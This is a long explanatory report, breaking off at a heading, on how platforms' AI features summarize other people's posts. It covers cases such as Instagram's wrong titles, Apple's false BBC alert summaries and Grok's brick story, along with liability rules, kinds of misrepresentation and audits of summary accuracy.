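# AI Summaries of Other People's Posts on Online Platforms: Accuracy and Responsibility

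## How platforms summarize other people's posts

Social networks, search engines and phones now show users text that a language model (software that writes by predicting likely next words) has generated from other people's posts. Some of this text is a summary of a post or comment section, and some is a judgment about whether a post is true. In this report, a summary feature is a function built into a platform that shows such text, and the post author is the person or organisation whose post it uses. Many of these summaries are convenient and harmless. A wrong one is a problem because the post author did not write it, the platform presents it as a digest of someone else's words, and the reader may never open the original.

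Sam Chapman, who works for the technology site Engadget, posted on Instagram about Bloomhunter, a board game he had created. Meta, which owns Instagram, had started generating titles and descriptions for users' posts and putting them in the code of the posts' web pages, where they appear only in search results. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* reported in December 2025 that the text generated for Chapman's post described Floramino, "a cozy puzzle game where you arrange gardens as a traveling florist", and added that the demo looked fun. Floramino is a different game, available on Steam. Someone who saw only the Google result would have thought the post was about Floramino, and Chapman would not have seen the mistake when viewing his post in the app.

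404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts*, which broke the story, described other users who had no idea that Meta was writing headlines for them. The novelist Jeff VanderMeer had posted an untitled video of a bunny eating a banana, and Meta's software titled it "Meet the Bunny Who Loves Eating Bananas, A Nutritious Snack For Your Pet". The title made VanderMeer appear to be giving pet-care advice. Meta told Engadget that the titles help people understand the content and "may not always be 100% accurate". Users who objected could turn off search indexing, though this apparently removed all their posts from search results, not just the AI titles.

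### What the features do

Instagram's titles each condense a single post. Apple's iPhone notification summaries similarly reduce a long message, or a stack of them, to about a line. The summaries are still available, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* (October 2026, for iOS 27) explains how to turn them on or off and choose which apps they cover. The phone's owner makes these choices, and the people whose messages are summarized have no such setting.

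Other features condense many posts together. YouTube sorts large comment sections into topics and summarizes them so that viewers can get the gist without scrolling. According to YouTube's *Explore comment topics*, as of August 2026, the feature works only in the mobile app, nobody can turn it off, and "quality and accuracy may vary" because no human writes the topics. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit tests AI-compiled product reviews*, reported in November that Reddit was testing a similar feature for shoppers, which turns users' comments into product overviews. Errors in these summaries are harder to trace to a particular post. A topic summary of several hundred comments may describe most of them well enough but leave out the views of a dozen people who disagreed, none of whom could point to a sentence that misquotes them.

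A third use begins with a question. On X, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, underneath somebody's post and ask what the post means. X listed Grok in June 2026 as available in every country where X itself is, with a warning that it may "missummarize, or miss some context". Requests to explain are in fact a small part of the traffic. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and classed 4.4% of the prompts as requests to explain, summarize or translate a particular item, against 17.8% that asked whether a claim was true. (Another language model did the classing, and its labels matched those of human checkers only moderately well.)

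Judging whether a post is true is a different task from summarizing it, even when the same chatbot does both. Readers can check a summary against the post itself, but checking a judgment about its truth requires outside evidence. X also has a slower way to add context, Community Notes, in which contributors write short notes on posts and rate one another's notes. Language models now draft some of the notes.

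Search engines now answer questions using other people's pages. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are blocks of generated text on the results page. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google described them in June 2026 as a core feature that users cannot turn off, although a "Web" filter hides them after a search, and conceded that they "can and will make mistakes". Social networks have begun to do the same with their users' posts. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Meta adds new AI search tool on Facebook* that Facebook gained a tool in June 2026 that answers questions by searching public posts. A public Facebook post written for friends and neighbours may now be used to answer a stranger's question.

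### From the post to the summary

Google explains how it produces its AI answers in a guide for website owners. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for example, the model generates several related searches to run at once, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google calls this technique query fan-out. Its ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the search index, and the model writes a response from the information on those pages. The results page shows the response with links to pages that support it. Retrieving information before writing a response from it is generally called retrieval-augmented generation. Some features don't need to search, such as notification summaries on a phone, which already has the text. It is useful to distinguish the steps because an error can enter at any of them, and the reader sees only the finished text.

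Platforms first determine which posts are eligible for summaries. For Google's AI features, a page must be indexed and able to appear with a snippet, and its site must be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. Whoever runs the site controls these settings, so a person who comments on someone else's forum cannot change them. On X, users can keep their posts out of Grok's answers by protecting their accounts, but this also hides the posts from the public.

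The usual mistake at this stage is to include posts that nobody meant as information. In *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post about the feature's rough first weeks, Google acknowledged that some answers had drawn on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", including the tip that glue will keep cheese on a pizza. The model may well have reproduced that tip correctly, but it was a joke and should not have been a source for cooking advice.

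Retrieval can also fail by returning a page about a namesake, a reply without the post it answered, or an old version of something the author has since corrected. With fan-out, the model writes the extra searches, so an answer may rest on posts that respond to a question the user never typed. Grok may not retrieve anything. X says the system decides for each query whether to search public posts and the web, and without a search the answer has to come from the user's prompt and what the model learned in training. Nobody outside Meta can tell from the result whether Chapman's Floramino was a retrieval error, with the software matching his post to the wrong game, or a mistake in the writing.

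Some errors clearly arise in writing the summary rather than in selecting the posts. In April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game against the Sacramento Kings, and people on X joked that he had been throwing bricks, which is slang for missing badly. Grok drew on these posts, which were about the right player and game, but generated a news item saying that Thompson had vandalized homes in Sacramento with bricks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) found the item at number five on X's list of trending stories. It described broken windows and an investigation by the authorities, and said that Thompson had yet to comment. Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* attributed the error to a literal reading of the slang, which explains why the item mentioned bricks but not why it mentioned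 an investigation.

Omissions are harder for a suspicious reader to catch than invented details because they leave nothing in the summary to check. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Kohno (2026) had language models summarize videos and found that most of the summaries left out the most central event. Models may do better with text posts, but a summary of a post can also leave out the main point even if every sentence in it is accurate.

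A link beside the generated text lets readers check it, but only if they click. Google had noticed that people hesitate to follow a link when they are unsure where it goes, and in May 2026 its *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* announced previews that show the name of the site or the title of the page. The previews should help, but they do not guarantee that the linked page supports the sentence next to it. Instagram's titles were easier to check than most generated text because they sat directly on a link to the post they described. However, they also appeared where searchers expect the page's own title, so searchers had good reason to think the post's author had written Meta's wording.

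### The people and companies involved

A summary can involve up to six parties, including a subject and a model supplier. The subject is the person or organisation that a post or summary is about, who may not be the post's author. The model supplier is the company whose language model writes the summary.

| | Instagram description, 2025 | X trending item, 2024 | Google AI Overview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
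| Post author | Sam Chapman | X users joking about missed shots | A forum user joking about glue |
| Subject | Chapman again, through his game | Klay Thompson | No person; the topic was pizza |
| Platform showing the text | Instagram, in page code that search engines read | X | Google Search |
| Model supplier | Meta's statement mentions only "AI" | xAI | Google |
| User who asks | Nobody | Nobody | The person searching |
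| Reader | Anyone who finds the post through a search engine | Anyone looking at the trending list | The same person |

No user asked for the Thompson item, so X cannot attribute it to a user's prompt, as it might with a reply from Grok. An AI Overview often involves another company, the forum or network that hosts the post, which played no part in wording the summary.

A misleading AI summary may distort readers' memory even when they have seen the original. In a related study by Kohno, participants watched a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian and later read an AI summary of it, which was accurate for some and misleading for others. On a recognition test afterwards, those who had read the misleading summary were significantly less likely to recall the event correctly. People who read only a summary have no memory of the original to check it against.

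The Thompson item falsely accused Thompson of a crime and misrepresented the people who had made the jokes by turning their banter into a crime story. Only the first harm has an established legal name, defamation, which is roughly a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. The people who joked would have little to sue over, because the item did not make them look contemptible and few people think less of a basketball fan for a joke about bricks. Chapman and VanderMeer are closer to having a claim, since the generated text appeared with their own posts, but a wrong game and a silly title are more annoying than damaging to a reputation. Legal complaints have mostly come from people who say they were falsely accused, and much less often from people who say a machine misrepresented their posts.

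One person can suffer both injuries. If a summary names a post author and attributes to her a view that her readers would find repellent, she is also its subject. That danger is greatest with a contested post, one whose truth, meaning or political import its readers dispute. For example, some readers may take an ironic post about immigration as mockery of a slogan, while others think it repeats the slogan sincerely. A one-line summary will usually have to choose one reading, and either way some readers will believe that the post author holds a position she was mocking.

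### Hosts, publishers and the two liability rules

Most of the law that applies to platforms developed around a simpler arrangement. An intermediary is a service that stores, finds or passes on content supplied by others, such as a search engine or a social network. A host is an intermediary that stores the content, as Instagram stores Chapman's post. A publisher, in the sense used here, puts a statement before the public and is responsible for it, as a newspaper is responsible for its articles and the letters it chooses to print.

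In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

The European Union's hosting exemption protects a service that stores users' content from liability for that content until the service knows it is illegal. Once the service knows, it keeps the protection only if it promptly removes the content or blocks access to it.

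Both rules concern information that somebody else supplied, but a summary feature produces text that no user wrote. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* notes that the American rule, as traditionally applied, presumes a user who posts and a platform that hosts. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, illustrates the difference with an example from X. If a user uploads a fake war video, X is hosting another person's content and its claim to immunity is strongest. If a second user asks Grok whether the video is real, Grok's answer is new information, and X may be partly responsible for creating it. Villanueva grants some force to the platforms' reply that a tool that merely restates or surfaces what others have posted still looks much like an intermediary. How far a given summary merely restates a post is partly a question of fact, which can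 be answered only by comparing the summary with the original.

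## What it means to misrepresent a speaker

A summary misrepresents a post's author when it would mislead readers about what she expressed. It may attribute to her a statement or position she did not express (misattribution), or it may leave out something that changes how the rest of her post reads. Detecting either fault requires comparing the summary with the post.

An author expresses roughly what readers who know the setting would take her to mean. The setting includes the thread she was replying to, the slang of her circle and any joke going round that day. Her private intentions do not determine what she expressed. If she types "can" when she means "can't", and nothing around the post reveals the mistake, a summary that follows her words represents her correctly.

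### Accuracy about the speaker and accuracy about the world

Suppose a man posts that a bridge will close on Monday, when it will actually close on Tuesday. The summary "He says the bridge will close on Monday" accurately reports a false post. If the software corrects the day and writes "He says the bridge will close on Tuesday", readers learn the right day, but the summary attributes a claim to him that he didn't make.

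A third version, "The bridge will close on Monday", leaves the man out, so the platform is now asserting the wrong date itself, with only his post as evidence. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call this viewpoint distortion. They found it in about a fifth of 192 AI summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. In one of their illustrative examples, the assistant offers to look for a recipe and the summary says it began looking, though the transcript cannot show whether it did. They regard the error as partly a matter of judgment, tolerable when little is at stake but a problem in, for example, a record of a customer's dealings with a bank. Summaries of contested posts are closer to the bank example, because a reader who sees "The vaccine was rushed" in a platform's own summary cannot tell that the source is one angry user.

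Whether a summary states "X says that p" or just "p" affects who is answerable for p. Dropping "X says" presents an unchecked claim as fact. If X never said p, keeping "X says" wrongs X. Attribution can also be made without words. Readers take a line of text under a newspaper's logo as the newspaper's report, even if it doesn't contain "says".

### The kinds of misrepresentation

The most obvious kind of misrepresentation is attributing to an author a statement they did not make in any form. Ramnath and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a steak and mushroom recipe but is summarized as asking for one with a side of greens. That addition is harmless, but adding a demand to someone's post about policing could do harm.

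A summary can reverse an author's stance by omitting very little text. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes an Apple notification summary about a "vaccine lawyer" helping to pick health officials, when the lawyer in the story was anti-vaccine. A summary can also harden a stance by overstating the author's commitment, as when "I'm leaning towards no" becomes "opposes the measure". Hardening is easier to overlook than reversal because the result sounds like something the author might have said.

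Dropping a qualification does much the same to claims of fact. *InFi-Check* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, includes an example in which the forecast that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in domestic cinema takings becomes a statement that it did. A summary is likely to leave out phrases such as "should", "in my town" and "if the figures are right" to save space, but in a contested post they are often the words the author would most want to keep.

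An AI summary can misrepresent a speaker by taking jokes, sarcasm or exaggeration literally. In January 2025, heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reported that Apple's summary feature had turned a chat message about a difficult hike into a suicide. Comparing the wording may not reveal this kind of error, since a summary can repeat the speaker's words without conveying what they meant.

A summary of a thread can attribute one person's words to another. This mistake is easy to make because people quote what they are about to attack. If Ali quotes Ben's claim that all landlords are parasites in order to reject it, a summary that attributes the claim to Ali misrepresents him as holding the view he was arguing against.

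Selective omission leaves out part of a post that readers need to understand the rest. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies mistakes in AI answers about research papers, separates omissions from incorrect statements and has a category for a missed main point. In one example, the answer left out an exponential scaling problem, the limitation behind all the other computational concerns.

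Features that merge many posts can also get the proportions wrong. If ninety commenters like a new bike lane and ten hate it, "Commenters are split over the bike lane" understates the support, while "Commenters love the bike lane" leaves out the ten who hate it. Models seem prone to the second error. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each question from people in the United States and asked them whether they thought their own opinion differed from most people's. Every model tested represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. *REFER* (2025) describes a possible remedy, in which one AI agent tallies how often each opinion occurs and another checks the draft summary against the tally. Small models may struggle with the tallying, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*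 (2026), and phones tend to run small models.

Added evaluation is a judgment, conclusion or reason that the author did not give. A single verb can add one, as when "she wrote" becomes "she complained" or "she admitted". For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), Lequeu, Labat and colleagues had four language models rewrite citizens' contributions to the Grand Débat National, a French public consultation of 2019, as clear and self-contained arguments. They then examined 100 of the rewrites that human annotators had corrected. Added analysis or conclusions accounted for 72% of the errors they found, even though they had told the models to add nothing. Some of the additions were justifications for the citizens' opinions. These can harm the citizen, because an opponent can then refute a bad argument that the citizen never made.

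### Checking a summary against the post

The usual test of faithfulness splits a summary into separate claims and passes only those the post supports. A claim fails if the post contradicts it or leaves it open. *Where did you get that?* (2025) further sorts the failures by whether the summary is inconsistent with the source about an action, the people or things involved, or a circumstance such as the time, or adds information that the source lacks. A claim that the post leaves open may still be true, so a checker who confirms it elsewhere could wrongly pass it.

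In an invented example, a user called Ruth writes, "I marched against the hospital vaccine mandate in 2021. These days I honestly don't know if I was right. But firing nurses over it was unjust, and I still think so." An AI might summarize her post in any of four ways.

| Summary | Result of the test | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine user says firing nurses was unjust | The post supports the view about firing. It leaves "anti-vaccine" open, since Ruth wrote about a mandate and not about vaccines. | Added evaluation |
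| Former opponent of vaccine mandate admits she was wrong | The post supports the past opposition. It contradicts the admission, since Ruth does not know whether she was wrong. | Hardened stance |
| User marched against vaccine mandate and calls firing nurses unjust | The post supports both claims. | Selective omission |
| User who marched against vaccine mandate is now unsure about it but still calls firing nurses unjust | The post supports all three claims. | None |

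A strict checker might mark the admission in the second summary as left open, but the summary fails either way. The third summary passes the test, but most readers would conclude from it that Ruth still opposes the mandate, even though she wrote that she no longer knows. The test checks only the claims that appear in the summary, so it cannot detect a missing one.

A checker can cover this blind spot by also listing the post's main points and asking, for each one missing from the summary, what readers will assume instead. If the summary omits Ruth's doubt, they will assume she has none. All four summaries also omit the year of the march, but that is unlikely to give anyone a wrong view of Ruth.

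Attribution needs a separate check. Ruth would agree with the statement "Firing nurses over the vaccine mandate was unjust," but her post supports only the claim that she thinks so.

### Apple's summaries of BBC alerts

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reached the United Kingdom in December 2024. Within days, it condensed three BBC News alerts on some iPhones into a line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was awaiting trial for the murder of a health insurance executive in New York, had not shot himself. The BBC noted that the other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which must have made the first more believable. *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, a later BBC article, reproduces the original alert beside Apple's version. The original described an angry outburst outside court by "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione",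 and Apple's summary kept his name and the shooting but made him the victim.

The BBC complained to Apple that month. By then the feature had already produced a similar error in the United States. On 21 November a summary of New York Times alerts had included the words "Netanyahu arrested", when the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. (The evidence is a screenshot that a ProPublica journalist drew attention to, and the BBC could not verify it independently.)

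The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* described more errors from 3 January 2025. One summary stated that Littler had won the PDC World Championship, when he had only won his semi-final and the final was still hours away. He did win the final that evening, but the summary still misrepresented what the BBC had reported that morning. Another summary stated that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story seems to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player. The software merged two people in the news, as it might merge two speakers in a thread.

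Apple replied on 6 January, promising an update to make clearer which text was a summary and pointing out that the feature was optional. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users". The objection is a good one, because people use notification summaries to avoid reading every alert. On 15 January Fowler (2025), a technology columnist at The Washington Post, received a summary of his own newspaper's alerts that wrongly reported that Pete Hegseth had been fired and two other members of Donald Trump's incoming cabinet had been confirmed.

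Apple gave in the next day and suspended AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps. The Star's *Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications* (2025) reported that the company revealed the suspension in a software update for developers. Summaries for other apps continued, in italics so that users could tell them from ordinary notifications, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

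News summaries returned with iOS 26 in the autumn of 2025, now with a footer that read "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Users who switched them on saw a red warning, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". The summaries may also have improved. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and could not recall any since the return, though this is one person's experience.

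The feature remains available, but Apple's on-device model still adds information that is not in the original text. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) found that the model invented an association in 15% of 900 ambiguous social scenarios. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers ran them through Apple's developer interface, so the figure is not an error rate for real notifications.

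The new footer fixes only part of the problem. Before the redesign, a line under the BBC's name looked like the BBC's own wording. Readers who notice the footer will know that software chose the words, but they will still assume the line describes what the BBC reported, so a wrong line still misrepresents the BBC.

### Jokes about Klay Thompson

The police investigation in X's false news item about Klay Thompson and the bricks came from a joke that fans were copying and reposting on the night of the game, not from slang alone. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024) reproduced the text. The joke's narrator tells everyone he is OK, explains that bricks have wrecked his window, and calls the sheriff. When the police ask whether he knows who did it, he names Klay Thompson.

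Nearly all of this has a counterpart in Grok's item, which Engadget quoted, including a note that nobody reported injuries. The item mentions several victims, perhaps because so many people had posted the joke. Axelrod (2024), writing for the sports media site Awful Announcing, also traced the item to a viral fan post, though only X could confirm which posts the software used. A later AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1183* (2025), calls the error "purported", but the item is well documented because Engadget and Axelrod quote the same text.

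Much of the item passes the support test if a checker takes the joke literally. Somebody did write that his window was gone and that Thompson was responsible, and even the careful wording that Thompson "has been accused" of vandalism fits the post. The item still misrepresents the posters because none of them was accusing Thompson of anything, as anyone who had seen him miss all ten of his shots would know. The definition therefore refers to what authors expressed in their setting and not just to their words. A few details, such as the claim that Thompson had not yet issued a statement, have no basis in the joke and are ordinary inventions.

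X advised readers in small print to verify Grok's outputs. Engadget reported that basketball fans responded with posts sarcastically confirming the story. Software that had processed the first joke as fact would have treated these posts as corroboration.

### Omission and disputed meaning

This definition could make every summary a misrepresentation, since every summary omits something. Ramnath and colleagues faced the same problem in their research. When they counted any missing detail as an error, 73.4% of their summaries had one. When they checked only whether the summary acknowledged each turn of the conversation, the figure fell to 29.7%. They call the first standard "extremely harsh" and place omissions in a grey area, because what a summary needs to include depends on who will use it.

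Under this definition, an omission counts as misrepresentation only if it gives readers a wrong belief about the author's position, so leaving out Ruth's doubt counts but leaving out the year doesn't. Deciding what readers will assume takes judgment, and people will disagree about marginal cases. American courts make a similar judgment about altered quotations. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Masson v. New Yorker, they consider whether the change materially alters the meaning.

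A notification may not have room for the only faithful and complete summary of Ruth's post, which is also the longest of the four. In that case, the platform can give only the topic, such as "Ruth on the hospital vaccine mandate." This is less informative than any summary in the table, but it cannot misrepresent her view.

A second objection is that a contested post may have no settled meaning for a summary to match. Trained readers do disagree. Lequeu and colleagues had political science specialists label passages in the French contributions as proposals, as observations or feelings, or as supporting reasons, and agreement was only moderate overall. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.80 for proposals, 0.61 for reasons and 0.52 for observations or feelings. A summary can probably report what people want with more confidence than why they want it.

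Some differences of interpretation are harmless, and *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* does not treat them all as errors. When asked how a study's interviews complemented or contradicted its survey, a model explained how the interviews added nuance to the survey's trends but did not list each point of agreement. That was a legitimate way to interpret the question. But people could argue over Ruth's post at length and still nobody could defend a summary that says she approves of firing nurses.

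Some posts have two defensible readings, such as an immigration slogan that may be sincere or may be mockery. A summary that presents either reading as the author's position goes beyond what the post supports. It can instead quote the slogan and add that readers disagree about whether the author meant it. If she has since explained what she meant, the summary can include her explanation but should attribute it to her, because people sometimes respond to criticism by claiming they were joking when they weren't.

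## How accurate AI summaries of contested material are

The best measurements of summary features in everyday use cover political news articles, not posts. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary functions built into three web browsers, Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Their results, published in July, were better than earlier audits had led people to expect.

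### News articles summarized in browsers

The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026 a script opened each page in each browser, requested the default summary and saved it. After discarding failed attempts, very short articles and video pages, they had 13,777 articles with a summary from every browser, or 41,331 summaries in all.

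GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, applied the support test to each sentence, passing it only if the article supported every fact in it. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences passed, the article contradicted 2.5%, and it neither fully supported nor contradicted the remaining 14.7%.

| Browser | Sentences supported | Sentences contradicted | Sentences left open | Summaries with every sentence supported |
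|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the most accurate sentences, but Comet produced far more summaries with no flawed sentences. This may be because Comet's summaries are shorter, or because its errors are concentrated in fewer of them.

To validate the automated labels, human annotators labelled 880 sentences from 90 of the summaries, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 94%. Two annotators who separately labelled 269 of these sentences agreed with each other on only 87% before settling their differences, so people cannot apply the test perfectly either. The annotators found that only 19 of the 880 sentences contradicted the article, too few to show how reliably GPT-5.5 detects contradictions.

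Of the 163 flawed sentences the browsers produced in the same sample, 51 had an attribution error, the most common kind. One summary credited "rights advocates and local officials" with expecting about 200 immigration agents to start pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, when a single advocate had given those details. Xia and colleagues regard most of the inaccuracies as minor, and they usually are for someone who wants the gist of the news. This error might matter more to the local officials, since the summary attributes to them a specific prediction they never made.

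Nine sentences, about 1% of the total, were entirely made up. Each was in a different summary, so a tenth of the summaries contained one. Other failures were harmless. Nineteen sentences added correct background, such as that two stock indexes are Indian, and one sentence marked "contradicted" gave the correct title of a book by Anthony Fauci, which the article had gotten wrong.

### From sentences to whole summaries

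Readers see a whole summary, so the share of summaries with an error matters more to them than the share of sentences with one. If a summary has five sentences and each has an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 12% (1 − 0.975⁵). With ten sentences, roughly the average in the human-checked sample, it would be about 22%.

The errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads who sued whom may repeat the mistake in the next sentence, and an article with many speakers gives it more chances to confuse them. Such clustering would put the same number of contradictions into fewer summaries. The share of five-sentence summaries with at least one contradiction must lie between 2.5%, if every sentence in an affected summary has one, and 12.5%, if no summary has more than one. The estimate of 12% is therefore close to the maximum.

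Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. After Xia and colleagues accounted for browser, topic and length, accuracy still varied considerably between articles, and much more than between outlets. Some articles seem hard for all three browsers to summarize. If every sentence had an independent 82.8% chance of passing, about 15% of ten-sentence summaries would be free of flaws, but the average across the browsers was 26.5%. Differences in length could explain part of that gap.

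### Political slant and emotion

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rated every article and summary on a scale from far left to far right. The summaries tended toward the centre. They were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral summary. Factual accuracy hardly depended on an outlet's politics. In Edge, for example, it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning ones.

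However, the browsers treated the two parties differently. They neutralized 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles alongside their summaries and concluded that the articles themselves explained at least part of the gap. Praise often depended on framing, which a summary easily loses, while articles hostile to Republicans tended to be critical throughout.

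Edge's summaries are harder to excuse. They reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge also called its summary "neutral", instead of the usual "concise", for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

The study left out Breitbart, a right-wing site, and the financial blog ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. According to Comet's message on Breitbart pages, this was due to the user's or organisation's settings, so it may have had nothing to do with politics. Still, a refusal is a form of unequal treatment, and measuring the accuracy of summaries cannot detect it.

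The browsers' summaries reduced anger more than slant. They toned down anger for 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added it for only 2.3% of those that didn't. They toned down fear for 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and added it for 11.7% of the others. The difference for fear is less certain because the automated fear ratings matched a human annotator's only 74% of the time.

Whether a milder summary is an improvement depends on what the author was trying to do. Readers of a news report may be glad to have its slant removed, but an opinion writer wants readers to know her opinion. Comet summarized one article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Donald Trump for something. Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and argues that the criticism oversimplifies the facts. Edge's version makes the writer seem less sure of her view than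 she was. Many political posts are closer to opinion columns than to news reports, and a calm summary of a post written to express fury leaves out what the author most wanted to convey.

### Audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union

In February 2025 the BBC reported that journalists who graded four AI assistants' answers about the news found significant issues in 51% of the answers. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotes the assistants attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article.

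The BBC then ran a larger audit with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions and graded 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and some kind of issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

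Answers to contested questions had significant issues more often than answers to simple ones. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 40% of the answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical segment from the broadcaster as reporting and misquoted it. The presenter had joked that the gesture was very explicit and "c'était pas un 'coucou nazi'" (it wasn't a "Nazi hello"). Gemini put the line in the present tense, added "non, non" at the end and presented the result as a quotation. It also linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of this.

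The 45% figure still circulates, for instance in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026), which covers the EBU's demand for enforceable accountability from AI companies. But the answers it is based on date from May and June 2025, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the audit, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37% since the first round.

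### Why journalists and automated graders disagree

The two kinds of audit tested different tasks. A browser starts from the page the reader has open, whereas an assistant has to find, choose and combine sources. Sourcing problems, the journalists' biggest complaint, hardly arise when there is only one source.

The studies also used different measures. Xia and colleagues report the share of sentences that passed, while the journalists report the share of whole answers that failed. The browsers do worse when whole summaries are counted, with between 58% and 88% containing at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. This is similar to the 81% of answers in which journalists found some issue.

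The standards also differed. GPT-5.5 checked summaries only against the article, but the journalists also cared about whether an answer was true. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues the errors they found, includes an answer in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 Canadian news story. The journalists marked it wrong because Sweden had joined by the time of the answer, bringing the total to 32. A check against the cited story would have passed it. Conversely, the automated check penalized a true statement in the Fauci summary because the article was mistaken.

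Journalists also object to omissions and small changes of meaning. The toolkit has a category for omitting a significant viewpoint, an error the support test does not detect. In another example, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The evaluator from Spain's public broadcaster called this a very relevant nuance, but an automated grader might well miss it.

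The journalists had a stake in the results, because they were grading how AI companies' products used their own employers' work. The toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, and deciding what meets that definition also takes judgment. Even so, the journalists' grades are probably a better guide than automated grading to whether an answer would mislead somebody. Automated grading is more useful for comparing products, since it can apply one test to tens of thousands of summaries.

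### Whether a stance survives

The rates of contradiction, altered quotation and softened slant all come from news articles or answers about the news, so none of them is an error rate for posts. A news article usually has an editor, complete sentences and a named source for each claim, and many posts have none of these. Evidence about posts has to come from smaller or more artificial studies.

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured whether an opinion stays the same when AI writes it up and then reads it. They gave a model a proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write a short argument. A second call to the same model, which could not see the first, read the argument and chose the position it expressed. The stance preservation rate is the probability that the two positions match, averaged over the five positions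 and 112 debate topics. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the default prompts.

The average scores hide a large difference between strong and moderate positions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593, recovering "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time and "disagree strongly" 98.2%, but plain "agree" only 14.7% and plain "disagree" 13.6%. Across the models, moderate positions often hardened into strong ones, neutral positions acquired a side, and some positions were reversed. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more room to reason raised its score to 0.775, but hardening remained the most common error.

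The test is strict, because it counts a shift from "agree" to "agree strongly" as a complete failure. It also doesn't measure how often a model misreads a person, because the error may come from the writing instead. A model told to "agree" may argue so forcefully that any reader would call it strong agreement. Liu and colleagues compared the model with human readers on one proposition and found signs of drift in both the writing and the reading. The result is still a reason for caution about summaries of contested posts whose authors hold mild or tentative views.

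### Models that reword people's posts

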